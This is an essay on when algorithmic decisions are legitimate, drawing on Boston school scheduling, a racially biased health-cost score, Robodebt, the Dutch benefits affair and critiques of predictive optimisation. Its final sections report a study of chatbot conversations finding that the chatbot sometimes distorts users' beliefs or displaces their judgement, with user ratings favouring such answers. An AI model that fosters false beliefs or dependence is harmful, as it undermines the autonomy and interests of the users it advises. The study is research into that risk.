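People give up nothing when they tell a pollster that no machine should make a decision. The participants who chose between a doctor with a 75 per cent success rate and a computer with a 95 per cent rate could see what they would lose by choosing the doctor, and most chose the computer. Still, 28 per cent chose the doctor, accepting 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases. That loss, about a fifth of the computer's successes, is larger than the average premium in either of the economists' experiments. But the choice was hypothetical, and the loss would have fallen on the patient in the story, not the participant.

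Real choices are not always better evidence of what people value. The students who bet on themselves risked only small sums in a laboratory. Hüholt and Szech's participants made a decision with real consequences for others, but they may have delegated it to feel less responsible rather than because they trusted AI. We can learn little from either experiment about whether the elderly woman would let a program choose her home, because her choice matters more than the students' bets and she has to live with the result herself.

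The evidence is reasonably consistent if people care about several things at once. They like to affect what happens to them, and some will pay to do so. They disapprove when an institution leaves a grave decision about someone else to a machine, although many accept it if the machine is visibly better or a person has the final say. They may also be glad to hand off an unpleasant moral choice of their own. None of these attitudes is strong enough in every setting to call people simply for or against machine decisions.

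### Whether wanting control is a reason to have it

Owens and colleagues point out that people are plainly worse off when they lose money through overconfidence, but less clearly so when they lose it because they prefer to be in control. Someone who pays extra for a room with a view has not made a mistake. Similarly, if the woman knows that a program would probably find her a slightly better home and still wants to choose, she may be happy to accept the difference. A council that overruled her for her own good would be ignoring the value to her of making the choice.

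People's wish to decide is a reason to leave them choices about their own lives, but not about other people's. Bartling and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic value of decision rights may help explain why managers value power. A bail judge may likewise enjoy using her own judgement, but if she overrules an algorithm as badly as most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, she harms defendants and victims, and her wish to decide gives them no reason to accept that harm.

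How strongly people want to control a decision is also a poor measure of their right to make it. Many of the quiz participants would pay nothing for control, but few people would conclude that a council may move them without asking. A woman whose family has overruled her for years may have stopped wanting control, but philosophers who defend personal autonomy generally think she is still entitled to decide.

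Public opinion has a more legitimate role when officials design a system for many people. If most citizens want a person to make the final decision on hiring or parole, a legislature has a democratic reason to require one, even if the public is wrong about what machines can do. But the experiments show that answers change easily with the question, so legislators should find out whether people still hold this view after seeing how many more mistakes the requirement would cause. Widespread belief that machines cannot feel also does not prove that they cannot, or that a good decision requires feeling.

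Before running its program, the council can ask the woman whether she wants to choose her new home alone, choose after seeing the recommendation, or leave the choice to someone else, so it doesn't need to infer her wishes from an average. It can ask her again once she has seen the homes.

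## What happened where optimising systems were put to use

A school district cannot give every family its own timetable, so it has to decide for many families at once. In 2017, Boston's public schools used one research team's algorithms for two such decisions, bus routes and school start times. The district adopted the bus routes and was still using the team's program in 2019, but it withdrew the start times within weeks of approving them.

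### Bus routes and start times in Boston

Boston Public Schools held a national competition for a better way to plan its buses, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the team's algorithm assigned pupils to stops, joined the stops into routes and matched vehicles to the routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) explains that the best plan was the one in which a bus could most easily go on to serve another school, rather than the one with the fewest buses for each school. The district cut its fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. The 74, an education news site, reports that the program did in 30 minutes what had taken ten employees 3,000 hours.

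A bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times, so the team could also work out which start times the district could afford. Officials mainly wanted high schools to start later, because research suggested that teenagers learn less well when school starts before 8 a.m., and to help minority pupils, who tended to have the less popular times. According to MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI*, the district had been trying to change its start times for decades but had not found a way that didn't triple the costs.

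The School Committee approved the new times in December 2017, the first change in 30 years. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 85 per cent of schools would have had to change their times, some by two hours or more. The district dropped the plan after protests from parents and from representatives of the disadvantaged groups it was supposed to help.

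The algorithm had apparently calculated correctly, and the Boston Globe's *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) put the responsibility on the people who set its aims. Those aims covered teenagers' health and fairness between groups of pupils, but not whether a particular mother could change her shift or who would look after a seven-year-old who came home two hours earlier.

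Families probably accepted the routes because better routes saved money without making most families reorganise their days. Staff could also correct a bad route by hand during the year, as Route Fifty describes. New start times would have helped some families but made life harder for others, and officials could not easily make exceptions, because moving one school back to its old time might leave another without buses. People also broadly agree on what makes a good bus route, but not on how much extra sleep for teenagers is worth if other children have to get up earlier.

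Parents in Boston could see exactly what the plan would do to them and could put pressure on the city before it took effect. They succeeded, but this left the old timetable in force, along with its disadvantages for minority and poorer families. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* reported in 2018 that few parents had thought about start times and teenagers' sleep before the district commissioned the algorithm. The team's computed alternative had drawn attention to a choice that officials had been making by default.

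Two of the Boston researchers later worked with San Francisco's schools. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes an interactive method for setting school timetables. The team gave officials thousands of reasonable schedules and tools for comparing them. According to the Darden School of Business, the district chose new times for 2021–22 and saved more than $5 million on buses. This suggests that people accept an optimiser more readily when it lets them make the trade-off. But California had already passed a law requiring later starts, so San Francisco's officials did not have to persuade people to accept them, as Boston's had failed to do. The researchers who report the success also built the tools.

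### A health score that predicted costs

Parents in Boston knew what the algorithm had proposed for them. American hospitals used a commercial health-care program to score patients, who were much less likely to find out their scores.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied a program that hospitals used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and its developers used cost as a proxy for need. That is reasonable only if treating equally ill people costs about the same. In the hospital's records, care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients had poorer access to care.

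At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that without this disparity, black patients' share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

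The researchers then trained their own models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's developer on a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84 per cent.

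The fault here lay in the objective, and changing it largely corrected the problem. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, raises the possibility that the health system wanted to reduce costs all along, without caring whose health would benefit most. In that case, cost was an accurate measure of the wrong goal, and improving the proxy would not have helped until the organisation changed its goal.

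Patients were in a poor position to demand that change, because someone who never hears about an extra care programme has no refusal to appeal against. The researchers could find the disparity because they had the scores and medical records of thousands of patients.

### Robodebt

Critics of government by algorithm often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, although it applied a fixed rule to tax records rather than optimising anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* describes how the scheme worked. Officials had long compared the income reported by people on benefits with their tax records, and staff had investigated the 20,000 most extreme discrepancies. Under the scheme, which the government established in 2015, the system treated every discrepancy as an overpayment and sent a letter demanding the money. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe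 it, and if they did not reply, the case went to a debt collector.

The system calculated debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. His A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight of unemployment and bill him A$5,850, although he owed nothing.

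By 2019, the scheme had identified about 734,000 supposed overpayments worth A$2 billion. In 2020, the government announced it would refund 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A parliamentary committee received evidence of at least two suicides connected with the scheme.

In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that social security law did not allow officials to establish debts by averaging in this way.

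*MIT Sloan Management Review*'s article blames the scandal on a habit of putting efficiency before other values. It recommends human checks, regular audits and a way to complain to a person, and concludes that these safeguards would very likely have prevented the scandal. They would certainly have exposed many false debts, since investigators had previously looked for other evidence before sending a demand. But the legal advice was also a safeguard, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Officials could have applied the same unlawful rule by hand, though they would have harmed fewer people before somebody stopped them.

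### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, attribute this to a predictive algorithm introduced in 2013. They report that 30,000 parents were wrongly accused, often on the basis of incorrect data, and had no means of redress.

The official inquiries describe a wider failure. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, found that the tax authority had stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected fraud by some of them or by their childcare agency. It also criticised the authority's all-or-nothing approach to repayment. A parent who had received €10,000 and could prove all but €100 of the contribution she had to make herself could have to repay the entire €10,000. The committee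 blamed ministers, parliament and the tax authority, as well as the administrative courts, which upheld the harsh interpretation for years.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority examined the algorithm's part in the childcare benefits affair in 2020. The tax authority had used a risk model to select applications for its staff to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

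The risk model affected which parents came under suspicion, and the repayment rule determined how much they lost. Demanding €10,000 over a missing €100 would have been disproportionate even if the model had been perfectly accurate. Under a fairer rule, a discriminatory model would still have led inspectors to the wrong people, but far fewer of them would have been ruined.

### Separating the faults

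| Case | Fault in the objective or proxy | Fault in the law or its application | How people could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Families' circumstances missing from the aims | None reported | Public protest before the change |
| Health score | Cost used in place of need | Not the issue in the study | Hardly at all, since patients did not know their scores |
| Robodebt | Average income used in place of actual income | Debts had no legal basis | By disproving the debt, sometimes with records seven years old |
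| Dutch benefits | Nationality used as a sign of risk | Discrimination, and repayment out of proportion to the error | Through courts that long upheld the repayment rule |

These faults need different remedies. A better target helped with the health score, but it would have done little for a Dutch parent facing an all-or-nothing demand, who needed a different rule and a court willing to question it. The man in the Robodebt example needed the government to use his fortnightly earnings and to prove a debt before demanding payment.

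Human review would not have corrected all of these faults. Dutch officials checked the applications the model selected, but they worked under the same rule and the same suspicion of fraud. Australian investigators had protected people because they had to find evidence before sending a demand and looked only at the largest discrepancies.

### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a more general claim than any single scandal could support. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but Robodebt doesn't, because people wrote its rule by hand and it predicted nothing.

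Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and descriptions of data-science competitions. They found 47 possible examples and closely studied eight that were widely used, important in people's lives, still in operation and reasonably well documented. The eight include COMPAS, the health score and a program that screens reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The others are used in hiring, lending, life insurance, suicide prevention and universities.

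By following the steps a developer takes, Wang and colleagues identified seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra teaching will not keep her.
- The program predicts something other than what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The data come from different people or conditions. One bail tool was developed on cases from 300 places, but in some courts that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common, so they detain too many people.
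- Much of social life is unpredictable. A crime may be a decision of the moment.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and the fairness theorems rule out a purely technical cure.
- People cannot effectively contest the result unless the organisation pays for explanations and reviews, which uses up the savings that made the program attractive.
- People adapt to the score. Officials rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted survival partly because it gave patients less reason to look after their own kidneys.

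Poor accuracy can also go unnoticed for years. In 2017, Epic, an American health-software company, released a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure of its accuracy is the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the program before a study in 2021 measured 0.63.

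The argument from these flaws to illegitimacy runs roughly as follows:

1. The public has accepted such systems because their developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
2. A system that exercises power over people must at least keep these promises to be legitimate.
3. The seven flaws undermine the promises.
4. The flaws arise from steps that all such systems share, and technical changes cannot remove them without giving up what made the approach attractive.
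5. So people should presume that a new system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They also allow exceptions for uses that need little justification, such as predicting who might like a holiday advertisement. A court that jails people needs far more, partly because those people cannot take their case elsewhere. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call these systems "presumptively illegitimate" and conclude only that predictive optimisation fails on its own terms.

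Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems for all seven flaws and report at least some evidence for all 56 combinations. But they had concrete evidence about the particular system in only 22 of these. COMPAS and the Allegheny program account for 12 of the 22, and the life insurance program for none. The other 34 combinations rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, such as research on a similar system. The researchers attribute many of the gaps to companies' secrecy, which is plausible and a good reason to demand disclosure, but the flaws in those cases are still likely rather than proven.

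### The reply that people are no better

The obvious reply is that people do worse, as Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. An interviewer, for example, may be swayed by whether a candidate is sweating. Solove and Matsumi reject this reply, which they call the "Awful Human Argument".

Many of the seven flaws, including the conflict between standards of fairness, also apply to people. Neither a parole board nor a program can foresee an impulsive crime. Rules that officials write can also fail to serve their purpose. The textbook chapter reports research on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, though helping those households seemed closer to the policy's basic goal. Few institutions would be legitimate if they all had to be accurate, fair and efficient to qualify.

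The objection that prediction is not intervention is also stronger in some cases than in others. Jon Kleinberg, who led the New York bail study, and his colleagues had argued that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, and taking one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no social problem like this. Bail decisions come closer than efforts to stop students dropping out, because jail is certain to stop a defendant from skipping court. But a judge who knows which defendants are likely to miss court still does not know whether a reminder would work as well as jail.

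Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they want more alternatives considered, such as setting a minimum standard for scarce university places or research grants and holding a lottery among those who meet it. An institution that did this would be admitting how little anyone can predict. They doubt that a lottery would suit bail decisions.

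Evidence that algorithms beat individual experts also leaves part of the objection unanswered. The textbook chapter, which shares two authors with *Against Predictive Optimization*, points out that banks and employers rarely let one person decide freely. Because individuals are biased and hard to understand, these institutions have procedures, which may include giving reasons and hearing challenges. When a program replaces the whole procedure, people can lose these protections even if its predictions are better. Officials may also skip the debate over how much each consideration should count. They have to discuss this when they write rules by hand, but when they optimise a prediction they mostly discuss what to predict.

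### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot usually advises the person whose decision it is, and that person can ignore the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that people were handing their judgement over to it. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic, which gave the study access to data few outsiders could obtain.

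Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Delegating or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not count on its own. Because they could rarely observe users' values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking what Claude thinks is mild, regularly asking whether one is a good person is moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance is severe.

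The model's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases. That is less impressive than it sounds on a four-level scale, because a grader who always answered "mild" would be wrong by more than one level only when the true answer was "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for delegated value judgements and delegated actions were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The ranking of the three changes when moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 moderate or severe cases of delegated action, 7,883 of delegated value judgement and 7,200 of distorted belief. Each group made up less than 1 per cent of the sample.

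Programming, which seldom raised concern, made up about 40 per cent of the use included in these averages. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner. A few came back to say they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than of conversations in general. Approval was lower than usual when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or made judgements that were not their own, but higher when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

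This matters because developers use people's ratings in training, and a rating given at the end of a chat leaves out later regret. However, when Sharma and colleagues repeatedly picked the answers that scored highest on one of Anthropic's own models of human preferences, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The model neither rewarded disempowerment much nor discouraged it. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

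Transcripts also show very little about what people do next. Suppose the elderly woman asks Claude where to live and replies, "Perfect, I'll take the flat." She might visit it the next day, dislike it and stay at home. She might move in and be glad, or regret it for years. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish these outcomes because they saw each conversation in isolation. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a decision have no reason to tell Claude.

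The transcripts also don't show what the woman would have done without a chatbot. She might have followed her daughter's advice just as readily, or put off deciding until the council chose for her. To find out, researchers would have to follow willing users for months and compare them with similar people who decided without AI.

### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. The health score showed that a program can predict costs accurately for both black and white patients and still pass over sicker patients. An inquiry with access to internal documents can also establish causes that outsiders could only guess at, as the Royal Commission did when it found the legal warnings about Robodebt.

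Published cases cannot show how often such systems fail, because people investigate scandals more than routine successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 government programs do serious harm. If journalists and researchers report on 40 of the harmful programs and 10 of the others, four-fifths of the published cases will be failures, although only a tenth of all the programs do serious harm. Wang and colleagues drew many of their examples from news reports and then selected for serious consequences, so their eight systems cannot represent all uses of prediction.

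The published record can also make these systems look better than they are. The people involved in a project often write the reports of its success, as they did for San Francisco's timetables. Some failures cause no scandal because nobody can see them. Patients did not protest against the health score, and it might have passed for a success if researchers had not been able to compare it with medical records.

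A public register of every such program, with independent audits of a random sample, would give a much better idea of how often they fail. Without one, a council that wants to use a program to place old people can still learn from these cases to check beforehand what the program actually predicts, whether the law allows the decision, and whether a resident could get a mistake corrected before she had to move.
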